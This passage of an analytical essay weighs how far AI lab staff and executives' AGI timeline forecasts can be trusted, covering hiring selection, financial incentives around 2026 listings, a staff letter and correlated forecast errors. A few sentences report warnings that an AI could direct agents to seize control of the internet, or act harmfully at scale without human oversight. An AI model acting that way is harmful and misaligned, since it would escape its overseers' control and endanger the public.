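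AI Impacts' median date for HLMI also moved 19 years earlier between the 2016 and December 2024 surveys, which is about as large as the whole gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the old data. Researchers outside the labs must have changed their minds, or people with earlier dates must have entered the field, or both. A change of wording alone has also moved the surveys' dates by more than 18 years. The two-decade gap therefore describes a disagreement among a few dozen people before 2015, and it can't be used to correct a lab employee's forecast in 2026.

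People who answer surveys may also misjudge how typical they are. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems capable of subjective experience, asked experts in AI research and policy to predict their own group's median answer to a question about timing. Their average guess was 32%, but the true median was 50%. The survey may have attracted people with short timelines, and the participants may not have allowed for this. Or professional pressure may keep people quiet about early dates, so that colleagues underestimate how many others expect them.

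### Whether labs hire for the belief

The labs' present strategy depends most on the belief in scaling, the view that larger models and more computing power bring general ability. If labs hired people for holding this belief, selection would explain much of why their staff expect AGI soon. The public evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI and supports only a weaker claim.

Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI's founders started the company because they believed AGI was possible, at a time when very few people cared and most of those who did thought the company had no chance. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he recalled looking for AGI projects to fund and finding one or two besides DeepMind. Researchers who wanted to work on AGI in 2015 had few places to do so, which would have concentrated believers in a few organizations.

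Belief in scaling came later. Altman told Stratechery that the founders had not appreciated how expensive their computers would need to become. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he dated the change to 2017, when the company trained a strong player of the video game Dota and found that a language model had learned something about meaning as well as grammar. After that, he wrote, they knew they had to scale up with massive computing power. These people had already chosen the lab, so selection cannot explain how they came to believe in scaling. Later recruits could see OpenAI's results and strategy before they joined, so selection can explain why they shared the belief.

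OpenAI's founders did not need to expect AGI soon to pursue it. Altman recalled a conviction that the work was worth doing "even with a small chance of success". Someone who sees a 10% chance of AGI within her career may still join a lab if she thinks nothing else would matter as much. Enthusiasm for AGI and short timelines often go together, but a lab can select for enthusiasm while only partly selecting for short timelines.

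Brockman's *My path to OpenAI* describes the same pattern from a recruit's point of view. He already regarded safe human-level AI as his life's goal when he left the payments company Stripe, and when Altman told him that the new lab's purpose was to build it, he decided he had found the right partner. He concluded that stating a goal boldly enough will attract the right people. But he also says he approached the field with "healthy skepticism" and was convinced by public evidence, such as progress in image and speech recognition. He once won over a doubtful friend by using his phone, offline, to translate text through its camera.

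OpenAI's recruiters ask for commitment to the company's mission. According to its *Interview guide*, OpenAI seeks people who are passionate about building safe AGI and recommends that candidates read its charter. Final interviews focus on the candidate's area of expertise, and the guide mentions no questions about when AGI will arrive or about scaling. In July 2025, the company advised applicants to prepare a thoughtful answer about why they want to work there (OpenAI, 2025). Speakers at its recruiting event *Careers at the Frontier Part Two* stressed curiosity, humility and concern for safety.

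If applicants already know a company's position on scaling, those who disagree can rule themselves out, and recruiters don't need to ask about it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company had settled the debate over how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI". In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz also describes the company dropping video generation to concentrate on its core language models. A researcher who thinks language models are a dead end would probably apply elsewhere.

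An OpenAI employee described this self-selection in comments on the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees*. He wrote that people avoid working on things they believe are completely doomed and like to work on whatever is fashionable. Beyond that, he said, most employees have no strong beliefs about where the technology is going, because they see their work as just a job. He also said that OpenAI's headcount had roughly doubled every year he had been there, and that new hires bring the culture of Google or Amazon with them.

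This is one employee's impression, but a growth calculation supports it. In the worked example, labs that grew from 56 researchers to 280 could keep a 71% share of early believers only by employing all 200 of them. A company that doubles every year grows fivefold in under two and a half years. Selection must therefore weaken as the labs expand, unless the supply of believers grows equally fast. It should be strongest among founders and the earliest staff, who are now the leaders making public predictions, and weaker among the engineers who arrived after ChatGPT.

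The same employee said that selective hiring was "very real", but he meant that many people who worry that AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI. Some who do join find the work stressful and leave. People who expect AGI soon often also fear extinction, so the labs lose some of the people with the shortest timelines. If half of the 200 early believers in the example were too worried to apply, and the rest joined at the same 20% rate, the labs would employ only 20 early believers and 16 others. The early believers' share would fall from 71% to 56%.

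Other commenters suspected that labs unintentionally select for beliefs through vague standards such as "culture fit". This is plausible, and job pages would not reveal it. One commenter warned that anyone who finds no sign of selection can always propose a subtler kind. A lab could easily test for selection by asking all recruits in their first week when they expect AGI, then comparing their answers with those of people who turned down its offers.

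### Forecasting groups

Professional forecasters of AI progress face the same selection problem, and their forecasts often serve as an independent check on the labs. The dispute over this became heated when former Epoch AI researchers founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labour. Some people in the AI safety community felt that Epoch should have avoided hiring researchers who would later speed up AI. Critics of this view replied that the surest way to avoid such hires is to hire only people who think AGI is near and dangerous, and that such a group's forecasts will reflect the views it hired for.

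Defenders proposed a compromise in which a forecasting group hires people whatever their views on when AGI will arrive but expects them to agree to the same rules of conduct, just as a newspaper employs reporters of different politics but forbids them all to take bribes. The critics answered that rules of conduct filter people too, because someone who thinks AI is dangerous will more readily promise not to found an AI company than someone who thinks AGI is decades away and harmless.

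I think the critics are right about the risk, but Epoch did not hire only people with short timelines. It employed Erdil, who thought rapid economic growth was decades away, and published his disagreement with Barnett. The risk is larger for a group whose staff all agree. If such a group and a lab both recruited people who already expected AGI by 2030, their matching forecasts would be only slightly stronger evidence than either forecast alone.

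### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

A person who joined a lab because she expected AGI soon may still be right. Rejecting a belief because of its origin is known in philosophy as the genetic fallacy. Selection makes a majority view among lab staff weaker evidence that AGI will arrive soon, but it gives no reason to think the view is wrong.

Selection can even raise the share of good judges at the labs. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 researchers are unusually good at interpreting public evidence, and that 80 of them expect AGI within ten years. For the total to stay at 200, 120 of the other 900 must expect it too. With the same joining rates as before, the labs still have 56 staff, of whom 71% expect AGI within ten years. But about 16 of the 56 are now good judges, or 29% of lab staff, compared with 10% of the whole field. The labs get this higher share without testing for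 judgement, because they draw more heavily on people who expect AGI soon, and in this example good judges are more likely to expect it.

A survey of beliefs would give identical results in both versions of the example, so an outsider couldn't use one to tell which version resembles the real labs. The history of scaling gives some support to the version with good judges. Other researchers could read about OpenAI's 2017 results, but few drew the same conclusion as its founders. Since then, the median forecast in AI Impacts' surveys has moved about two decades closer to the believers' view. The believers were right that scaling would take the technology a long way, but that doesn't show they are right about when AGI will arrive.

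A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of long-term AI researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind to surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion are theists, but this doesn't show that most philosophers are. The specialists in either field could be right, because they have spent the longest on the arguments. But how many of them hold a view depends on who chose to specialise, so an outsider has to look at the reasons they give.

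Field and colleagues' interviewees remarked that "deep believers" leave academia for the labs, so the researchers who remain at universities are also more sceptical on average than the field was before the believers left. This effect was small in the first example, because the labs hired only 56 of 1,000 people, but it is much larger in a speciality from which labs hire most of the experts.

Suppose there are 100 specialists in training large language models, evenly split on whether AGI will arrive within ten years. The labs hire 40 of the 50 who expect it and 10 of the 50 who don't. Then 80% of the specialists inside the labs expect AGI within ten years, compared with 20% of those outside. A journalist who treats the specialists outside the labs as neutral will underestimate the share of all specialists who expect AGI by 30 percentage points, the same amount by which lab staff overrepresent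 it.

### Two comparisons with early flight

People who argue that the researchers who think hardest about building AGI deserve more weight than the larger number of AI researchers who work on something else often cite the Wright brothers, who flew in 1903. A poll of engineers in 1900 might have found that most of them thought powered flight was far off, but unlike the brothers, few of those engineers had tried to build an aircraft.

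The other side replies that we pick the Wright brothers only because we know they succeeded. In 1900 nobody could have known which enthusiasts to trust. A fairer comparison includes everyone who devoted themselves to flying machines, such as the members of a society that began promoting heavier-than-air flight in 1863. It should also include enthusiasts for technologies that never worked, since AGI may be one of them.

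Defenders of the AGI researchers accept the wider comparison and think it still favours the researchers. They argue that members of the society probably made better predictions than engineers who knew about sailmaking, bicycles or combustion engines but had seldom thought about combining them.

Neither side in this exchange knew what the society's members had predicted. This matters because a member who in 1863 expected powered flight within ten years would have been right that heavier-than-air machines would fly, but wrong by 30 years about when. The Wright brothers' success is therefore good evidence that enthusiasts can be right about whether something is possible, but weaker evidence that they can predict when it will happen.

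MIRI's collection of predictions contains a similar case from AI. Among predictions made before 2000, the median year by which AGI researchers thought human-level AI would more likely than not exist was 1988, compared with 2031 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts warns that these early figures are noisy, but they suggest that the specialists who had chosen to work on AGI expected it decades too early, while their more sceptical colleagues could still be right.

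## Commercial and fundraising incentives

The specialists whose early predictions of human-level AI were decades too soon may simply have been enthusiasts. A lab leader making such a prediction in 2026 also has a financial stake in whether people believe it, as do many of the lab's engineers.

That stake can affect both what people say and what they believe. It can reward a chief executive who privately expects AGI in 2040 for telling investors 2028. It can also lead people to sincerely believe what benefits them, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. For example, an engineer who owns shares in a lab and wants her work to matter may find the arguments for 2028 more convincing than she otherwise would, and then give that date honestly.

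Commercial incentives can distort what staff say about AGI timelines or what they believe. Anonymity and legal penalties for lying reduce the first distortion, because the speaker gains less by shading the truth. They don't help with the second, since an engineer whose beliefs have shifted would give the same date in an anonymous survey, in court or to her sister. Paying for accuracy, as the LEAP panel does, could help with both because it gives her a reason to check her own reasoning.

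### What leaders and staff stand to gain

The sums grew very quickly in 2026, and Anthropic went public. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*, the company confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator on 1 June and filed it publicly on 26 October. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI had neither listed its shares nor published a prospectus by then.

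| Company | Month in 2026 | Event | Money raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March | Private round | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic | May | Private round | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | June | Public offering | $85.7 billion | About $1.8 trillion |
| Anthropic | November | Public offering | $81.3 billion | About $1.5 trillion |

Anthropic's November valuation uses the offer price of $83 a share and includes employees' options and similar rights. The shares first traded at $111.50, valuing the company at around $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). That was about twice the valuation at which private investors had bought shares six months before.

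Lab leaders speak to several audiences, and investors matter most when a company has large bills to pay. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It needs investors to expect enormous demand for AI, and the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon gives them one reason to.

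Investors now have reasons besides AGI to fund the labs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, about 12 times that of a year earlier. At that rate, the offer price valued the company at roughly 22 times its annual sales, which is expensive, but an investor with no opinion about AGI could pay it for the growth alone. When Microsoft put its first $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI had very little revenue, and the hope of AGI was most of what it had to offer. The financial reward for predicting that AGI will come soon is larger now than it was then, but the labs probably depend on it less.

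Recruits may also prefer a lab that expects to succeed soon to one that offers the same pay for a 30-year project. Journalists write more headlines about predictions of AGI in 2027 than in 2055. An early date can help or hurt a lab's dealings with governments, because officials who expect AGI within three years may speed up permits for power stations or write strict rules. Moran notes that advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A lab leader's public warnings could become evidence in such a case.

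Staff gain mainly through their shares. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, apart from the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell freely. An engineer whose shares were worth $1 million at the offer price would have held about $1.34 million at the first trade, and could have sold about $134,000 worth. The value of the rest would depend on how investors valued Anthropic in the following months.

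An employee's own forecast doesn't move the share price, so she gains almost nothing by giving a falsely early date on a questionnaire. If money affects her forecast, it does so by changing what she believes. Status and a sense of purpose can have the same effect, since long hours are easier to justify if she believes the work is the most important of her lifetime. But these motives don't always favour early dates. Someone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic may find it easier to keep building it if she believes it is far off. A few employees have also given up unvested equity to leave.

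A lab could measure how equity affects its staff's AGI forecasts by comparing pairs of similar engineers who joined a year apart. Their grants may differ greatly in value because the share price rose between their start dates. If the engineer with the more valuable grant consistently predicted an earlier date for AGI, and the two had agreed when they were hired, money would be a likely cause.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

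Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, published the best-known version of the argument that financial incentives shape AGI timelines in her July 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described an organization that expected AGI within 20 years and said it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help other people build AGI sooner. One of her colleagues called this a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

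Taylor argued that project leaders have to justify their budgets, and that an AI project is worth more if success is near. Funders therefore reward leaders who predict early success, whether they are lying or merely hopeful. Her main recent example was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years, and the European Union backed the project with a budget of about a billion euros, but it never produced the simulation.

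She also compared talk of falling behind in AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials exaggerated the Soviet arsenal to win money for weapons. Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build intelligent computers. The project prompted similar fears abroad and then missed its goals.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in the comments to using the word "scam" for people who honestly report beliefs shaped by unconscious bias. In effect, he was saying that Taylor had mixed up the two kinds of incentive. He agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic about AI, for roughly the reasons she gave. But he said most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked at nonprofits, so a bias in industry didn't count against their arguments. He had also often heard believers in early AGI complain that they couldn't speak openly for fear of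 looking like cranks, so each side felt silenced by the other.

Alexander's point about nonprofits is weaker now because many people from those circles have joined the labs. It still has some force, because people who expected AGI soon before they owned any shares cannot have got the belief from the shares, so their cases are evidence of selection. Taylor's argument also has a limit. It gives a reason to think that funded forecasters name dates that are too early, but no way to tell whether they are early by two years or by 40.

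Other critics of Taylor's kind of argument point out that hype has to fool people who are risking their own money, and that raising billions for something that obviously won't work is hard. Sceptics answer that bubbles are common and that many investors don't understand the technology. Investors also don't need to expect AGI soon, so high valuations are compatible with widespread doubt about AGI. Ignoring risk and delay, a 5% chance of owning a company worth $30 trillion is worth $1.5 trillion, the value Anthropic's buyers put on the whole company.

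### How far a leader's forecast should move a listener

How much a listener should discount a lab leader's forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a listener gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and a lab leader says it will come "soon". The leader would say this with probability 0.95 if AGI were coming by 2030, and with probability 0.80 if it were not, because investors and recruits like to hear it either way. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 divided by 0.80, or about 1.19.

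The listener multiplies her prior odds by this ratio. Her odds rise from 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, to 0.51, so the leader's statement raises her probability by only four points, from 30% to 34%.

If an anonymous employee would say "soon" with probability 0.80 when it is true and 0.30 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2.67. The listener's odds that AGI is coming soon rise to 1.14, a probability of 53%.

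| Who says "soon" | Chance of saying it if true | Chance of saying it if false | Likelihood ratio | Listener moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 34% |
| Five lab leaders, if independent | 0.95 each | 0.80 each | 2.36 | 50% |
| Anonymous employee | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 53% |
| Anonymous employee whose shares affect her beliefs | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.60 | 41% |

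Five leaders together would shift the listener's belief slightly less than one such employee would, and real leaders are not independent, since they read the same results and compete for the same investors. The last row shows a bias that anonymity doesn't remove. If owning shares makes an employee more likely to believe AGI is coming soon when it isn't, her answer is weaker evidence even though she is sincere.

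A leader who said "not soon" would be far more informative, because people seldom make statements against their own interest without a reason. In the example, the probability of a leader saying this is 0.05 if AGI is coming soon and 0.20 if it isn't, so hearing it would lower the listener's estimate from 30% to about 10%.

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, but they help in assessing a common objection, that companies in effect pay their executives to predict early AGI. Readers raised this objection with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, after he cited lab leaders' predicted dates in his case for AGI by 2030. They compared the leaders to tobacco executives talking about the safety of smoking, and to Elon Musk, who has promised for about a decade that fully self-driving cars were roughly a year away.

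Todd answered that he would neither defer to the leaders completely nor ignore them. Someone who wants to know how fast cars will be in five years could sensibly ask the car industry, even though carmakers like to boast. He has also argued that the leaders see the next generation of systems first and have been closer than most people about recent progress, though too optimistic. He added that his case did not rest on their forecasts. In the example above, Todd and the objectors are both right, because the leader's statement raises the listener's estimate by a small amount, four percentage points. They still disagree about the 0.80 probability that leaders would say "soon" when it was false. If knowledge of unreleased systems made leaders less willing to do that, and the probability fell to 0.50, the listener's estimate would rise to 45%.

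One of the objectors' best arguments, made in 2025, was that Anthropic reportedly projected $34.5 billion of revenue for 2027, a modest sum for a company whose chief executive expected Nobel-level AI by then. OpenAI's reported projection for 2029 was $100 billion to $120 billion. Todd replied that revenue would lag behind capability and that investors might not have believed higher figures. The objectors then asked whether OpenAI was telling the truth about AGI while misleading its investors about revenue.

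Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, far more than it had projected. The cautious figure in its investor presentation was therefore not a sign of modest prospects. But fast revenue growth isn't AGI, and the low projection doesn't make Amodei's date right.

### Contracts that depended on AGI

For several years OpenAI had a direct financial interest in whether its technology counted as AGI. Its contract with Microsoft, its largest early backer, gave Microsoft a licence only to technology that fell short of AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had been reached. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit.

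In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's board would no longer decide whether the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such claim, and OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so. In April 2026 they stopped tying the payments to AGI. Under the terms they announced, a declaration of AGI no longer changes what either company owes the other. OpenAI pays the revenue share through 2030, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though other companies can now have one as well.

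The old clause gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI early and Microsoft an incentive to deny it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that a company announcing its own AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". This view matched Microsoft's interest under the contract, though he may well have held it anyway. OpenAI never invoked the clause. The clause applied to whether AGI had arrived, so OpenAI gained nothing under it by forecasting AGI in 2028. It therefore explains little about the dates OpenAI's executives gave.

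The Information reported in February 2026 that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI depended on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. If so, OpenAI could collect the money by going public, which is easier to do and much easier to verify than reaching AGI.

### What Anthropic told investors in writing

Amodei's interviews carry little legal risk compared with Anthropic's prospectus. Under US law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false statement in the company's registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If they sued over an interview, they would generally have to prove intent or recklessness. Congress protects many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but that protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

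In a 2015 case about the company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't untrue merely because events prove it mistaken, so a wrong forecast isn't automatically a false statement. A company can still be liable if it didn't hold the opinion or if it left out facts about the opinion's basis that investors needed. A lab that cites "internal estimates" in a prospectus could therefore be liable if it has none.

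Anthropic changed the most important passage about AI progress in its filings within eight days. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the first amendment, dated 2 November, in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, define this as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

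On 10 November Anthropic filed a second amendment declaring that it had met the threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

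The declaration gives no date for AGI, but it should affect anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. If AGI was six years away at the old pace, a lasting doubling of the pace would put it three years away. A sceptic who thought it was 40 years away could accept everything Anthropic declared and still expect to wait 20 years.

Amodei is more specific about timing when he speaks for himself. In September he warned that within six to 12 months an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the prospectus, Anthropic described a similar danger, systems that could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", but that sentence gives no timeframe.

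Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan in Anthropic's prospectus as "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this. Amodei described the same feedback loop at Davos. But Anthropic also wrote that it doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

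凤凰网 also reports the sceptics' view that a prospectus is partly disclosure and partly promotion, so a claim about self-improving AI may be a sales pitch. The law only partly protects against this, because investors usually sue over dangers that a company hid and seldom over dangers that failed to appear. Anthropic put its claim about faster progress among its risk factors, which fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages. Companies going public commonly list many risks.

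Even so, the amendments are better evidence than an interview would be that Anthropic's leaders sincerely expect progress to speed up, because anyone who bought shares relying on an invented estimate could sue the company. But the threat of lawsuits doesn't prevent sincere wishful thinking, and lawyers may not catch it.

### Leaders with similar interests and different dates

Leaders with similar financial interests have given different dates for AGI, which suggests that money alone doesn't set them. At Davos, Amodei's and Hassabis's dates were years apart. Hassabis then moved towards Amodei's dates during 2026, with no known change in his financial interests large enough to explain it. LeCun doubted for years that language models would lead to human-level intelligence while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, though he also had his own research programme to promote.

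These cases show that something besides commercial interest affects what leaders say. They can't show that their AGI forecasts are unbiased, because a pressure that made every leader's forecast five years earlier would leave the differences between the forecasts unchanged.

The leaders' interests also differ. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which pays for research out of a very profitable advertising business, while Anthropic has had to raise money from outsiders. In January Anthropic's leader, who needed investors more, gave the earlier date, as one would expect from Taylor's argument. That is one comparison between two people, and Google's stake in Anthropic, worth more than $100 billion, complicates it.

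### The staff letter

In July 2026, employees of several frontier labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement on the pace of AI development. On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories, which then had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

| Employer | Signatories | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
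| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The letter matters because slowing the industry would probably reduce the value of its shares. An engineer who signs gains nothing from investors, and customers are unlikely to hear of her, so executive marketing doesn't easily explain a thousand signatures from rival companies.

Company leaders signed the letter alongside staff, including Amodei and Clark, the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki) and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, which takes little courage. The 267 anonymous signatories may have felt more exposed, though some people dislike having their names on public lists.

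The employer totals can't be compared directly because Google has many times more employees than Anthropic. Its 191 signatories are a much smaller share of its staff, which could mean that Google's employees worry less, or that a smaller share of them work on frontier models or heard about the letter. The signatories also include a recruiter and an account executive, whose views on AGI may come from colleagues.

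The letter is at best indirect evidence of when its signatories expect AGI. People who expect it in 2028 have a strong reason to want time for safety work, so they are probably over-represented among the signatories. But someone who expects it in 2045 could also sign out of worry about existing systems. The organizers could have learned much more by asking each signatory for a median date.

### Amodei's call to slow down

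On 12 September, about six weeks before Anthropic's public filing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the whole industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Moran quotes his argument that the risk could fall greatly if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability". This implies that he expected those levels soon, since someone who expected them in 2055 would hardly think one extra year mattered so much.

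Slowing down seems to be against the interests of a company that is about to sell shares. The usual reply is that a warning also advertises the product, because a system that could endanger humanity must be very powerful. Suppose a leader would call for a slowdown with probability 0.30 if AGI were coming by 2030 and 0.10 otherwise. The call is then three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2030, and a listener who thought this 30% likely should move to 56%. If the leader would issue the warning with probability 0.25 even when AGI was far off, because it is good advertising, she should move only to 34%, the same as if he had merely said "soon".

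Some evidence favours the cynical reading. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators unilaterally but wants any wider slowdown to apply to the whole industry. An industry-wide slowdown would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, and it could help whichever company is already ahead. Investors didn't seem to mind the essay either, as the shares opened 34% above the offer price.

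Anthropic's sales material counts against the idea that its warnings about AI were aimed at investors. In a video shown to investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" in which humanity solves ancient problems, though he also said that Anthropic must manage the risks carefully, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. If alarming warnings sold shares, Anthropic would have had good reason to lead its pitch with them. The warnings might still help to attract recruits or persuade governments.

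Amodei went further on the day of the listing, promising that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems for as long as it needed to be confident they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported. Outside shareholders will find it hard to stop him because the seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

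If Anthropic held back a profitable model while its rivals kept releasing theirs, the lost profit would make Amodei's sincerity much harder to doubt. The decision would be weaker evidence about his predicted date for AGI, because a model can be too dangerous to release years before anyone would call it AGI.

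## Shared views inside labs and inside universities

Suppose an engineer joins a frontier lab with no shares in it and no strong opinion about AGI. A year later she expects AGI by 2029, although she has seen nothing that outsiders haven't. Her colleagues' views might explain the change, since selection and money can't.

Staff of the same lab read the same results and internal messages, so one misleading result can push all their forecasts in the same direction. Disagreeing can also damage a person's reputation, so a lab researcher who doubts that AGI is near, or a professor who thinks it is, may keep quiet, and their colleagues don't hear the objections. An engineer who hears ten colleagues predict AGI in 2028 may treat these as ten independent forecasts, even if all ten took the date from the same talk.

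### Copying colleagues and learning from them

In an information cascade, each person copies those who came before and adds no information of her own. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which a person's best choice no longer depends on her private information, so a cascade can form even when nobody is foolish or timid.

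Their standard example also works for a question about AGI. Suppose staff at a lab say in turn whether AGI will arrive by 2030. Both answers are equally likely at the start, and each person has a private hint that is right 60% of the time. Ann's hint points to yes, so she says yes. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her answer. If his own hint agrees, he says yes, and if it points to no, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also says yes. Carol's hint points to no, but she knows that Ann's pointed to yes and that Bob's probably did too, so she says yes against her own evidence. Dan learns nothing from Carol's answer, so he is in the same position she was and says yes, as does everyone after him.

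If each hint is right with probability p, a cascade settles on the right answer with probability p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). When p = 0.6, the first two people give the same answer 76% of the time, so a cascade usually starts with the third. The cascade settles on the right answer 63% of the time, however many people join in, which is barely better than the 60% one person would achieve alone. If a hundred people shared their hints and followed the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time.

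Staff can also come to agree by learning from their colleagues, in which case the agreement rests on everyone's evidence. An engineer who shows a colleague an unreleased model finishing a week of work gives that colleague evidence, while one who says "2028, obviously" over lunch gives only a conclusion. Secrecy makes it more likely that colleagues share only their conclusions. *Reflections on OpenAI*, a memoir by an engineer who joined the company in May 2024 and left about a year later, describes it as very secretive, with several Slack workspaces that had different permissions. Someone on another team may have a good reason for their predicted date but be unable to share it.

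A pure cascade is less likely when people name exact dates. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that people who can choose from a continuous range usually shift their answer a little in response to private evidence, and that others can learn from the shift. If Ann and Bob said 2029, Carol might say 2032, and Dan would notice her doubt. Cascades become more likely again when office conversation reduces forecasts to "soon" and "not soon", as it often does, or when people face all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to take a job.

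Speaking order matters too. If the first speaker is known to have slightly better information than the rest, everyone follows her and the group uses only one person's evidence. A chief scientist can have this effect by giving his date for AGI at a company meeting. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the judges of the Sanhedrin voted in reverse order of seniority, which limits the influence of the eldest. A lab could likewise collect its junior staff's forecasts before its leaders announce theirs.

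Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little information that a small public surprise can reverse them. The belief in scaling has lasted at OpenAI since about 2017, which counts against explaining it as a pure cascade. A belief that survives for years needs good evidence or something else to sustain it, such as social pressure, since conformity lasts longer when people punish dissent.

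### Why 100 colleagues can count as three

Even colleagues who think for themselves can make the same mistakes. Let r be the correlation between any two colleagues' errors (0 if unrelated, 1 if identical). If everyone's errors are equally large on average, the opinions of n colleagues count for as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones.

The formula gives the number m of independent forecasts whose average has the same error variance as the average of n correlated forecasts. If one person's error has variance σ², those variances are σ²/m and σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The formula follows from setting them equal and solving for m. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed more generally that dependent sources carry as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

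If the errors in 100 colleagues' forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the group is equivalent to about three independent forecasters, since 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) is 100 / 30.7.

| Number of colleagues | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the errors of any two colleagues have correlation r, the group's forecasts count as at most 1/r independent opinions, however large the group. At r = 0.3, expanding the group from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion, while one outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's adds a whole one.

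Correlated errors also make a group look more reliable than it is. Suppose each colleague's forecast typically misses by ten years. At r = 0.3, the 100 forecasts would have a standard deviation of about 8.4 years. Someone who treated them as independent would expect their average to miss by about ten months, but it would typically miss by five and a half years. At r = 0.6, the colleagues would agree more closely, but their average would be less accurate.

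Nobody has measured r for AGI forecasts, which would take many forecasts with known outcomes. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, collected average correlations between experts' estimates in other fields. The average was 0.60 among 13 *Time* magazine managers and sales staff who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Estimates also agree when everybody is right, so the correlations between experts' errors may be lower. Even so, an r of 0.3 does not look like an extreme assumption.

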